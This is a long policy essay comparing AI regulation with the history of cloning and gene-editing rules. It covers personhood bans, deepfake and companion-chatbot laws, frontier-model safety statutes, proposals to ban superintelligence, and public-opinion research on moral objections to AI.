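The most openly religious of these proposals failed. In January 2026 Joe Nicola, a Missouri state senator and pastor, introduced a bill declaring that AI cannot be conscious. It would have barred AI systems from marrying, owning property or holding senior management jobs. "Our rights come from God," he told Parham. The state senate passed the bill, but a House committee unanimously rejected it in May, after the Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the Koch brothers, argued that it would stifle innovation. A similar bill pending in Ohio would class AI systems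 as "nonsentient entities" and rule out marriage to them. No state recognises such marriages.

Delaware's secretary of state, by contrast, wants to create companies that AI systems run entirely. These companies could own assets and go to court, and their owners would have a liability shield. Delaware earns much of its revenue from registering companies, so it has more to gain from the idea than Idaho does. Shawn Bayern of Florida State University suggests that legislators should consider each right separately and ask whom it would help or hurt. The answer may differ between the right to hold a bank account and the right to marry.

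The four laws also do less than a creation taboo would require, since none of them stops a company from trying to build a conscious machine. A similar cloning law would have let laboratories clone people but denied the clones any rights.

### Fake nudes and artificial friends

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording fabricated by software, often by putting one person's face on another's body. Pornographic deepfakes of actresses began to circulate on Reddit in late 2017. Within two years, Virginia extended its law against sharing nude images without consent to cover deepfakes.

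Congress did not make it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or fabricated, until the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Since May 2026, the Act has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In June 2026, the Act was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by a Washington law firm.

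The politics of the Take It Down Act resembled those of the video privacy law passed after Robert Bork's rentals became news. Elliston Berry was fourteen when a classmate in Texas circulated fake nude pictures of her in October 2023. She campaigned for the bill alongside Senator Ted Cruz and Melania Trump. Meta, Snap and TikTok supported it, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and it became law nineteen months after the incident. Civil-liberties groups, which had few allies, warned that platforms would delete lawful material rather than risk a penalty.

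The law treats real and fabricated photographs alike, and it punishes publishing an image but not making one. The offence is against the victim's consent and dignity, much as in older privacy laws. Many people find these images disgusting, but the law's wording points away from classifying it as sacred.

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, also prompted rules after families went public. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI over his suicide. New York passed a law the following spring that requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. The law took effect in November 2025, and a Californian law that imposes extra duties towards children followed in January 2026.

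New York went much further on 27 October 2026. According to *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026), companies may no longer offer anyone under eighteen, or users whose age they have not confirmed, a chatbot that claims to be alive, to have human emotions or to be in a romantic relationship with the user. The chatbot also may not use flattery designed to keep children talking, or urge them to keep secrets from their parents. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the state can order a company to destroy AI models trained on data it collected unlawfully. The state Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

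Governor Kathy Hochul argued for the ban on chatbots claiming to be alive by citing harm to children, and the bill's sponsors limited it to users under eighteen. Adults who prove their age may still have a chatbot that professes love. Someone who thought it wrong in itself for a machine to pose as a person would have no reason to exempt them, so the ban doesn't seem meant to defend the line between people and machines, although it sounds that way.

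Laws that protect children can also come late. On the same day, Hochul signed a law requiring basic security in internet-connected baby monitors. Her office cited tests published in 2015 by the security firm Rapid7, which gave eight of nine monitors an F and the other a D.

Framing AI laws as child protection does seem to protect them once they exist. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to draft a federal proposal that would override state AI laws, but told them to exempt child-safety laws. Even so, some proposals to protect children are too restrictive to become law. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's chatbot law but vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the company could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom said it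 might amount to a total ban.

### Catastrophe without a catastrophe

California's SB 53 was the first American statute aimed at disasters that might be caused by frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the next January. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and a model escaping its developer's control.

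California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with fifteen days in California. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature's original version allowed $10 million. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act's duties on the most capable models began in August 2025.

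Legislators argued for these laws almost entirely in terms of safety. They acted before any AI system had caused a disaster on that scale, so the visible-victims explanation fits these laws poorly. The closest precedent is the regulation of recombinant DNA. In both cases, prominent scientists in the field warned of the danger, only a few institutions could do the work, and the first rules required precautions those institutions had already accepted.

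An earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and let the attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 dropped most of what the companies had objected to, and Anthropic, another leading developer, endorsed it. The safety arguments were just as strong in 2024 as in 2025, but the bill that passed was much less burdensome for the companies.

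### Has anyone banned superintelligence?

No call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work, has become law. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the best-known call in October 2025. The statement's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and religious figures such as Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

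The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence is less absolute than a cloning ban. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of a bill to halt data centre construction, quotes it as saying that the prohibition should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". Someone who thought it sacrilege to make a superior mind would not drop the objection once engineers agreed on how to control it. The institute's better-known 2023 letter came closer to a creation taboo when it asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It sought a six-month pause in training the largest models, which no government imposed.

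On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to twenty years in prison. Sanders framed the risk as loss of control, asking whether people want a system that "could act independently of human control". Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

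The bill is also hard to apply. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. AI already proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a company and a prosecutor could disagree about whether the company's current product is illegal. The cloning bills avoided this problem because it is clear whether a doctor has placed a cloned embryo in a woman.

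Voters may want a ban less than its supporters hope. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people tend to choose a middle option when a poll offers one. But people with a sacred objection would be expected to refuse that option.

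### Is opposition to AI moral?

Unlike the surveys on genetically modified food, studies of AI have measured moral opposition while legislatures are still deciding what to do. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines on AI as in those on modified food and vaccines. Its sharpest rise in AI headlines came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, four months after Idaho's personhood law took effect, so that rise could not have prompted the law.

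The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about uses of AI such as art, legal tools, chatbots and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6 to 44 per cent, depending on the use. Most opponents answered much as the absolute opponents of modified food had, saying for example that they would object even if the technology proved beneficial. Inbar worked on both projects.

One result counts against the hypothesis's central distinction between unease about artificial persons and worry about rights. The researchers tested whether people have separate moral attitudes to different uses of AI or one attitude to AI in general, by measuring how closely their answers about each use correlated. A single underlying factor fitted the answers best. If the two reactions were distinct, objections to a robot lover should have followed a different pattern from objections to an automated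 lawyer. However, the uses did not include police surveillance or a sentient machine, so a wider list might have revealed two attitudes.

Opponents typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. The researchers interpreted these reasons as justifications for what people already felt. Gray and Schein's objection to the food research applies here too, because people who talk about harm may actually be worried about harm.

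A follow-up avoids part of that problem by observing behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after the other, for a task in which using AI would have helped them. An increase of one standard deviation in the earlier moral score was associated with a 42 per cent drop in AI use. People gave up a benefit, which is better evidence of a sacred value than a survey answer. But people who decline to use a tool may not want to forbid it to everyone else, and the task did not measure whether they did.

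In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each participant judged twelve, marking whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rating how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Called it unnatural | Called it risky |
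|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 62% | 94% |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Being someone's robot lover | 1.89 | 97% | 42% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 51% | 64% |
| Deciding who gets government benefits | 3.59 | 20% | 49% |
| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 | 38% | 63% |

People find the robot lover and the automated judge almost equally unacceptable, though for different reasons. So a threat to due process can provoke as strong a reaction as an unnatural relationship when people can picture the threat. People object much less to the scoring that governments already do on benefits and crime, and this part of the result fits the hypothesis.

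For uses by organisations, the researchers estimated acceptability from the share of people who ticked each quality:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

For criminal sentencing, this gives a predicted score of 1.83, very close to the actual 1.85. Risk lowers the score by about 1.5 points and unnaturalness by about 1.3, so unnaturalness matters even for a use that most lawyers would discuss only in terms of rights. Across all 100 uses, the five qualities predicted 91 per cent of the variation. Some of that may come from people keeping their answers consistent, since those who disliked a use had just ticked its faults. Balancing the ratings of people who accepted a use against those of people who rejected it reduced the figure to 47 per cent.

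### Two-thirds would ban sentient AI

A survey question about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, comes closest to testing a creation taboo directly. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 66 per cent of a representative sample of 1,099 Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 per cent in 2021. Support was 57 per cent in a second sample, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The Prolific participants were less religious and had used AI more, but such differences did not reliably explain the gaps between the samples. Eriksson and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so their figures may understate how strongly the public objects.

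Earlier results from the same survey project suggest that people object to more than sentience. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent a ban on AI smarter than humans (*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024)). The small gap suggests that a special horror of making minds adds little to a general wish to stop powerful AI. Opposition to altering people was slightly higher. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72 per cent wanted a worldwide ban on robot-human hybrids.

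People who would ban sentient machines may still see worth in them. In the 2023 survey, 71 per cent said that sentient AI would deserve respect, while 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. Participants in the study by Eriksson and colleagues mostly found it acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24 out of 7). A legislator who votes against AI personhood therefore runs little risk of offending voters.

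Religion plays some part in these attitudes. *God or the Machine?* (2026) found that the more religious people were, the more anxious they were about AI in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. In a sample of 411 religious Americans, those who were more religious saw AI as more of a threat. The American study also measured aversion to playing God, and the results suggest that moral objections to interfering with nature may be part of the reason. Neither study measured opinions on what the law should forbid. The American study also left out people with no religion, so it cannot show how believers differ from everyone else.

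### Cheap rules passed and costly ones failed

The table below counts from two dates for each technology, its first public demonstration and the start of wide use. For deepfakes, these are late 2017 and 2023, when apps for making fake nudes spread through schools. For companion chatbots, they are the launches of Replika in 2017 and Character.AI in 2022, and for frontier models, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The dates for AI video interviews, 2014 and 2018, are very rough. For New York City's hiring law, the table uses the same dates as earlier.

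| Rule | Main argument | Lag from demonstration | Lag from wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI personhood: Idaho, 2022 | Human dignity | Rule came first | Rule came first |
| Intimate deepfakes: Virginia, 2019 | Consent | 1½ years | −3½ years |
| Intimate deepfakes: US, 2025 | Consent and children | 7½ years | 2½ years |
| Companion chatbots: New York, 2025 | Suicide and children | 8 years | 3 years |
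| Frontier models: California, 2026 | Safety | 5½ years | 3 years |
| AI video interviews: Illinois, 2020 | Rights | 6 years | 2 years |
| Hiring tools: New York City, 2023 | Rights | 35 years | 23 years |

Idaho's law has the shortest lag, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the other laws, the type of argument makes little difference. Illinois regulated AI interviews on grounds of consent and privacy about as quickly as California regulated frontier models on grounds of safety. New York City's lag for hiring tools is long mostly because the count starts with software from the 1980s. If the count starts with recent AI instead, the gap between scoring and everything else nearly disappears.

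Cost to companies better distinguishes the proposals that succeeded from those that failed. In each row below, a proposal that would have burdened companies failed or never took effect, while a less burdensome one on the same subject became law.

| Main argument | Lighter rule that became law | Heavier rule that did not last or pass |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Personhood laws in four states | Missouri's bill on property, management and marriage |
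| Children | California's duties for companion chatbots | California's bill to keep many of them from children |
| Safety | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
| Rights | Colorado's replacement AI law | Colorado's 2024 AI Act |

The pattern holds for all four kinds of argument, including the sacred one, which supports the view that organised opposition affects timing more than framing does. However, four hand-picked pairs are not a proper sample, and the pattern is unsurprising because light rules are easier to pass in any field. New York's 2026 chatbot law is a partial exception, since it restricts companies heavily but passed the Assembly with no votes against it, after the public had learned the names of children who had died.

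Beliefs about what a human being is gave legislators a reason to write personhood laws, as the creation taboo had given them a reason to regulate cloning. No machine had sued, no victim had come forward and no industry wanted the rule. Nobody had much reason to oppose the laws either, but weak opposition does not explain why anyone wrote them.

A taboo and weak opposition are not enough to produce a ban, however. No state has banned building sentient AI, even though two-thirds of Americans say they would support doing so and no company advertises a sentient product that a ban would take off the market. The obstacle may be that nobody knows how to write such a law. Scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine can feel, so inspectors could not enforce the ban and companies could not be sure that their ordinary chatbots complied. A legislature can deny machines legal personhood without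 answering that question.

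## Should AI risks be framed as violations of something sacred?

People who want AI regulated sooner could describe its dangers as offences against something sacred. Whether they should depends on whether this framing would speed up the law and whether the law would be any good. The framing could bring a law sooner and still do harm, because legislators who act early know least about the technology.

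### Would it make legislators act sooner?

Framing AI risks as violations of something sacred would probably help some rules pass. Four American states passed laws denying AI personhood partly because of beliefs about what a human being is, and hardly anyone opposed them. Missouri's more openly religious bill failed once business groups objected. Most of the AI risks that worry people come from companies with a lot to lose, so rules framed this way would usually meet organised opposition.

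A shocking event doesn't necessarily make the public want stricter rules either. *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024) tested this on 1,075 Americans in July 2020. Everyone read a short description of gene editing. Some then read an invented news story about scientists who had deleted genes linked to breast and prostate cancer from a group of babies. The story was set in the United States, Britain or China. All participants then rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

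The American version of the story reduced support for public research funding, support for patients' access to gene-editing treatments, and trust in American scientists, each by about half a point. It did not measurably increase demand for stricter regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted strict rules. The effects of the foreign scandals were statistically indistinguishable from those of the American one.

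A story about edited babies also made people less willing to let patients have gene-editing treatments. Revulsion at one use of a technology seems to spread to its other uses. The same could happen with AI, since Americans' moral objections to its different uses appear to reflect a single attitude. A campaign that made romantic chatbots seem monstrous might reduce support for medical AI without producing a law on either use.

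### Is repugnance wise?

In June 1997, soon after the news about Dolly, the cloned sheep, Leon Kass made the best-known argument for letting revulsion guide the law. In the later law-review version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) concedes that revulsion is not an argument, but says that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He argues that nobody distrusts their horror at father-daughter incest or eating human flesh just because they can't fully explain it. He therefore treats widespread revulsion as evidence that something is wrong, and puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

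Kass also gave reasons that don't depend on revulsion. He argued that cloning would be an experiment on a child who could not consent to it. The child would have the genes of someone who had already lived, and people would always compare the two. Choosing those genes would turn having children into a kind of manufacture and give parents too much control over who the child became.

He thought the president's ethics commission had made a serious mistake by objecting to cloning mainly on grounds of safety. If scientists made it safe, the commission would have no agreed reason left to oppose it. Likewise, a legislature that objects to superintelligence only because nobody can control it will have no objection once somebody can. Many people would consider that the right outcome, but someone who thinks it wrong to create a superior mind would not.

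The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Hiding from humanity*, replied to Kass that disgust is too unreliable to guide the law. People have felt it towards Jews, women, gay men, mixed-race couples and people with disabilities. They often feel none towards things that do real damage, and may even admire greed and sharp business practice. Kass must therefore either defend all that past disgust or provide a test that separates wisdom from prejudice, and Nussbaum finds no such test in his essay. She adds that most of his examples, such as rape and murder, harm someone who has not consented, so the law can condemn them without appealing to disgust.

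Nussbaum thinks indignation, unlike disgust, is an emotion with a proper place in the law, because people can give reasons for it. In the Reason interview *Discussing Disgust*, she contrasts a parent angry about a child's murder with someone who finds gay men disgusting. The parent can give reasons that lead other people to share the anger, but the other person can't give comparable reasons for the disgust.

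Mary Midgley offers the best reply on Kass's side. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argues that a gut feeling sometimes reflects a legitimate objection that people cannot yet put into words. She thinks they should take the feeling seriously at first, work out the objection, and then accept or reject it. This gives Kass the kind of test Nussbaum asked for. But once people have spelled out a good objection, a legislator can rely on it and no longer needs the disgust.

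Gonzalez-Arnal's *Are chimeras 'natural'?* goes further, arguing that the feeling shouldn't count at all in judging the biotechnology that produces chimeras. Midgley links the feeling to chimeras being unnatural, but Gonzalez-Arnal replies that, according to current evolutionary biology, they aren't.

The two sides would also interpret fading disgust differently. Kass complained that decades of films and jokes had made people more comfortable with the idea of cloning. Someone who thinks repugnance is wise would want legislators to act before it fades, while someone who thinks it is prejudice would say that its fading may be how people discover they were wrong, as many did about mixed-race marriage. Psychologists can measure how quickly an aversion fades, but that doesn't show which interpretation is right.

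Prejudice against AI could extend to people. Users who love their chatbots are easy targets for contempt. Most Americans in one survey wanted a ban on robot-human hybrids, and a carelessly worded ban might cover a paralysed patient who controls a computer through a brain implant.

### Four costs of taboo-driven rules

Some rules that come from a taboo are mostly symbolic. The personhood laws, for example, leave companies free to try to build a conscious machine. A symbolic law may do little harm in itself, but it can let legislators feel they have dealt with the subject.

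A more serious drawback is deadlock, which stopped Congress from banning cloned babies. Kass's essay suggests that revulsion at cloned babies did not make deadlock inevitable. He preferred to ban cloned embryos in research too, because he feared that someone would eventually implant one. But he told scientists who disagreed that the research could go ahead if an absolute ban on implantation came first. The House rejected a bill along roughly those lines in 2003. Congress might have banned cloned babies if members had been willing to treat the embryo as a separate issue. Legislators could make the same mistake with AI by insisting that a bill on one danger also settle whether machines can have minds.

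Taboos can also stop people from responding to new evidence. Nussbaum describes experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin that distinguish disgust from fear of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once someone has removed the poison, but they refuse a sterilised cockroach. Many won't even swallow one sealed in a capsule that would pass through them undigested. The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines about two and a half years after issuing them, as fears about safety eased. By contrast, the rider on edited embryos prevents American regulators from considering an application, however good the evidence.

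The last drawback is that work may move abroad. To measure this, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt identified more than 100,000 researchers who had published on genetic engineering between 2002 and 2021. They tracked moves between countries using the researchers' listed employers, and scored 39 countries by how strict their gene-editing rules were. They then compared moves before and after CRISPR arrived in 2012, expecting the new tool to make permissive countries more attractive. The main analysis covered only people who had published before 2012.

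Researchers became less likely to move to stricter countries after 2012. For each point by which the destination was stricter than the country they were leaving, on a scale from about −2 to 3, about 0.03 fewer researchers a year moved between the two. By this estimate, Germany lost about 31 researchers between 2012 and 2019, or roughly four a year. Researchers in an unrelated field showed no such change. Stricter countries also had fewer clinical trials and patent applications after 2012 than the study's model would otherwise predict.

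Four researchers a year is a small loss. The score also measures strictness from any motive, so the study cannot show that rules based on a taboo drive people away more than rules based on safety. But the research that offends people most may also be the most likely to move abroad. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt cite American scientists who took embryo research to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law. They also found that a scandal abroad damages support at home, so a country that forbids an offensive experiment may still suffer the backlash when someone performs it elsewhere.

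Some AI companies could leave more easily than others. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt note that moving is harder when a technology needs expensive equipment. Training the largest models requires huge data centres, but a small firm that sells romantic chatbots could move with little more than its software. So a taboo against artificial lovers would probably be easier to evade than limits on the largest models.

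### Do dramatic dangers crowd out ordinary ones?

In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people who encountered stories about the danger that AI could destroy humanity became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. The experiments, published in April 2025 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, tested the common criticism that talk about AI catastrophe distracts people from harms such as biased hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, reports the result.

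This counts against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry. But legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff, and the review notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and official attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

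The legislative record is mixed. California passed its laws on catastrophic AI risk and companion chatbots within weeks of each other. But the EU banned systems that make fake nude images in the same amendment that postponed its rules on AI in hiring and credit, though the main argument for the delay was that technical standards were missing.

Hoes and Gilardi's result also doesn't show whether sacred language would distract people from scoring and surveillance, because someone can fear extinction without thinking that AI offends God or nature. An experiment would have to describe artificial minds as a desecration and then measure concern about scoring and surveillance.

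### Dignity as a frame for both kinds of risk

Campaigners may be able to appeal to both the sacred and rights. Pope Leo XIV drew on both in *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The date therefore connected AI with the Church's teaching on labour and economic power.

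Parts of Pope Leo's new letter are about the sacred. He writes that no machine can replace the human splendour revealed in Christ (quoted in LaPresse, 2026), and he warns that treating AI as God is idolatry. Yet he doesn't call the technology "inherently evil". He says it is "never neutral" because it takes on the characteristics of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it (quoted in Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*).

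Other parts are about power and fairness. Crux, a Catholic news site, reports that Leo objects to a logic of efficiency that treats people as a means to an end. That objection would apply to a lender that uses a formula to refuse someone a loan without explanation. Gregory Kaebnick writes in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* that Leo also favours more open intellectual property, so that a few very rich people don't control AI.

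Human dignity gives believers the same reason to care about artificial minds and unfair scores. It also leaves room for compromise, because people can believe in it and still negotiate how long a company may keep data.

The word "dignity" is weak because people agree on it too easily. In 2005 the UN General Assembly condemned cloning that was "incompatible with human dignity" after governments had failed to agree on which kinds of cloning to prohibit. Nussbaum, like Kass, values dignity, and she accepts it as a core value of a liberal state. But she objects when Kass also appeals to "our given human nature", because she thinks that appeal may depend on religious beliefs that other citizens don't share. A legislator who relied on the encyclical would face the same objection.

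Kaebnick argues, on grounds that non-believers could accept, that people have to judge what AI does and regulate it, even if it comes to seem godlike. He is responding to a founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers, who told a New York Times reporter that AI "displaces God". Plato asked whether things are good because God chooses them, or whether God chooses them because they are good. Kaebnick asks the same question about AI and finds it easy to answer, because an AI system could choose something terrible and its choice would not make that thing good.

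### Who should draw the line?

Somebody still has to turn a general value into a rule. In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, takes Britain's regulation of IVF as a model. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) quotes her praise for its "careful setting of boundaries and pursuit of consensus". She sees the same fears about corporate influence and "what it means to be human" in today's AI debates as in the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s. Her example suggests an AI commission like Mary Warnock's, which would hear from opposing moral camps and look for a rule both could accept.

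Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks IVF was an easier case. Its purpose, helping infertile people to have a child, was unusually clear, so people could more easily agree on what went beyond it. He also thinks Harding exaggerates how pioneering the British law was, and that her account depends heavily on the personal qualities of Warnock and Margaret Thatcher. Harding concedes that willingness to compromise is scarce in the technology industry.

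Two other features of the British case would be hard to repeat. Six years passed between the Warnock report and the Act, and AI may change far more in that time than IVF did. Warnock also proposed a limit that anyone could check by counting days. Inspectors can measure the computing power used to train a model, but they can't determine from that whether the model is dangerous or can feel.

The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is the other model people often suggest. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) says the conference is widely seen as a success. Scientists complied with the moratorium that preceded it, and lawyers, journalists and officials attended the meeting.

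Scientists set the agenda and left out both the morality of creating life and the question of who should control the technology. The narrow agenda helped them agree quickly on workable precautions.

A similar meeting on AI could be even narrower. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Experts from AI companies might discuss precautions against biological weapons, but they would have less reason to ask whether anyone should build artificial minds, or who should profit from them.

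Vermeer compares AI with genetic engineering and three other technologies, and suggests that different kinds of AI need different models.

| Technology | How governments and scientists handled it | Kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Treaties and controls on physical materials | Dangerous, expensive systems that need equipment inspectors can monitor |
| The internet | Public funding, with standards left largely to private bodies | Systems that pose little risk |
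| Genetic engineering | A voluntary pause, then agreed guidelines | Systems that are easy to obtain but may be very dangerous |
| Encryption | American export controls, later mostly abandoned | Vermeer urges caution about copying this model |

The export controls on encryption slowed its spread, but determined users still obtained it. The controls also probably cost American software companies sales and left security weaknesses that researchers were still finding in 2023. According to Vermeer, they failed largely because the government, scientists and companies no longer agreed on what the rules were for.

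Vermeer's account of gene editing gives another reason to be cautious about framing AI risks as violations of something sacred. Scientists observed the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, when the argument was about safety. After He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, leading scientists could not agree on whether to call for another moratorium. Vermeer thinks they disagreed partly because ethics played a larger role in that debate. However, they were arguing mainly about whether a moratorium would help, and no country expressly permits anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

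### Drafting rules on personhood, scoring and catastrophic risk

A legislator drafting a personhood law could follow Midgley's advice and write down the objection behind the feeling. The clearest objection is that a company should be liable for the damage its system does. A law can bar AI systems from owning property or shielding their makers from lawsuits without declaring that they cannot be conscious, a claim that may turn out to be false. A review date would also make sense. Kass opposed one for cloning because it implied that the objection was temporary, but uncertainty about machine consciousness may be temporary.

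Scoring is a poor fit for sacred framing because it seems to provoke little revulsion. Few Americans appear to find it unnatural for AI to decide who gets government benefits. Indignation is a better basis for regulating it. Almost anyone can understand the complaint of the German woman who was refused a loan and could not find out how SCHUFA had calculated her score. That complaint leads directly to rules that give people an explanation, a way to correct errors, and a human who will reconsider the decision. Outright bans are easier to justify for practices that legislators can define narrowly and that few companies depend on, such as social scoring.

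Safety arguments have already produced laws on catastrophic AI risk in California, New York and Illinois. A taboo is attractive here because it might last. A company can argue every year that a danger has passed, and legislators who care only about safety may eventually be persuaded too soon. A taboo's resistance to argument is valuable when one mistake could be irreversible, but harmful when the rule itself is wrong.

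One solution is to reserve absolute prohibitions for acts that an inspector can recognise, such as releasing a model that has failed a specified test of whether it can help make biological weapons. For less clear-cut dangers, legislators could borrow a different idea from Kass, who wanted supporters of cloning to prove that it offered some great benefit available in no other way. They could require developers to show that a powerful system is safe enough to release, and regulators could change the standard of proof as they learned more.
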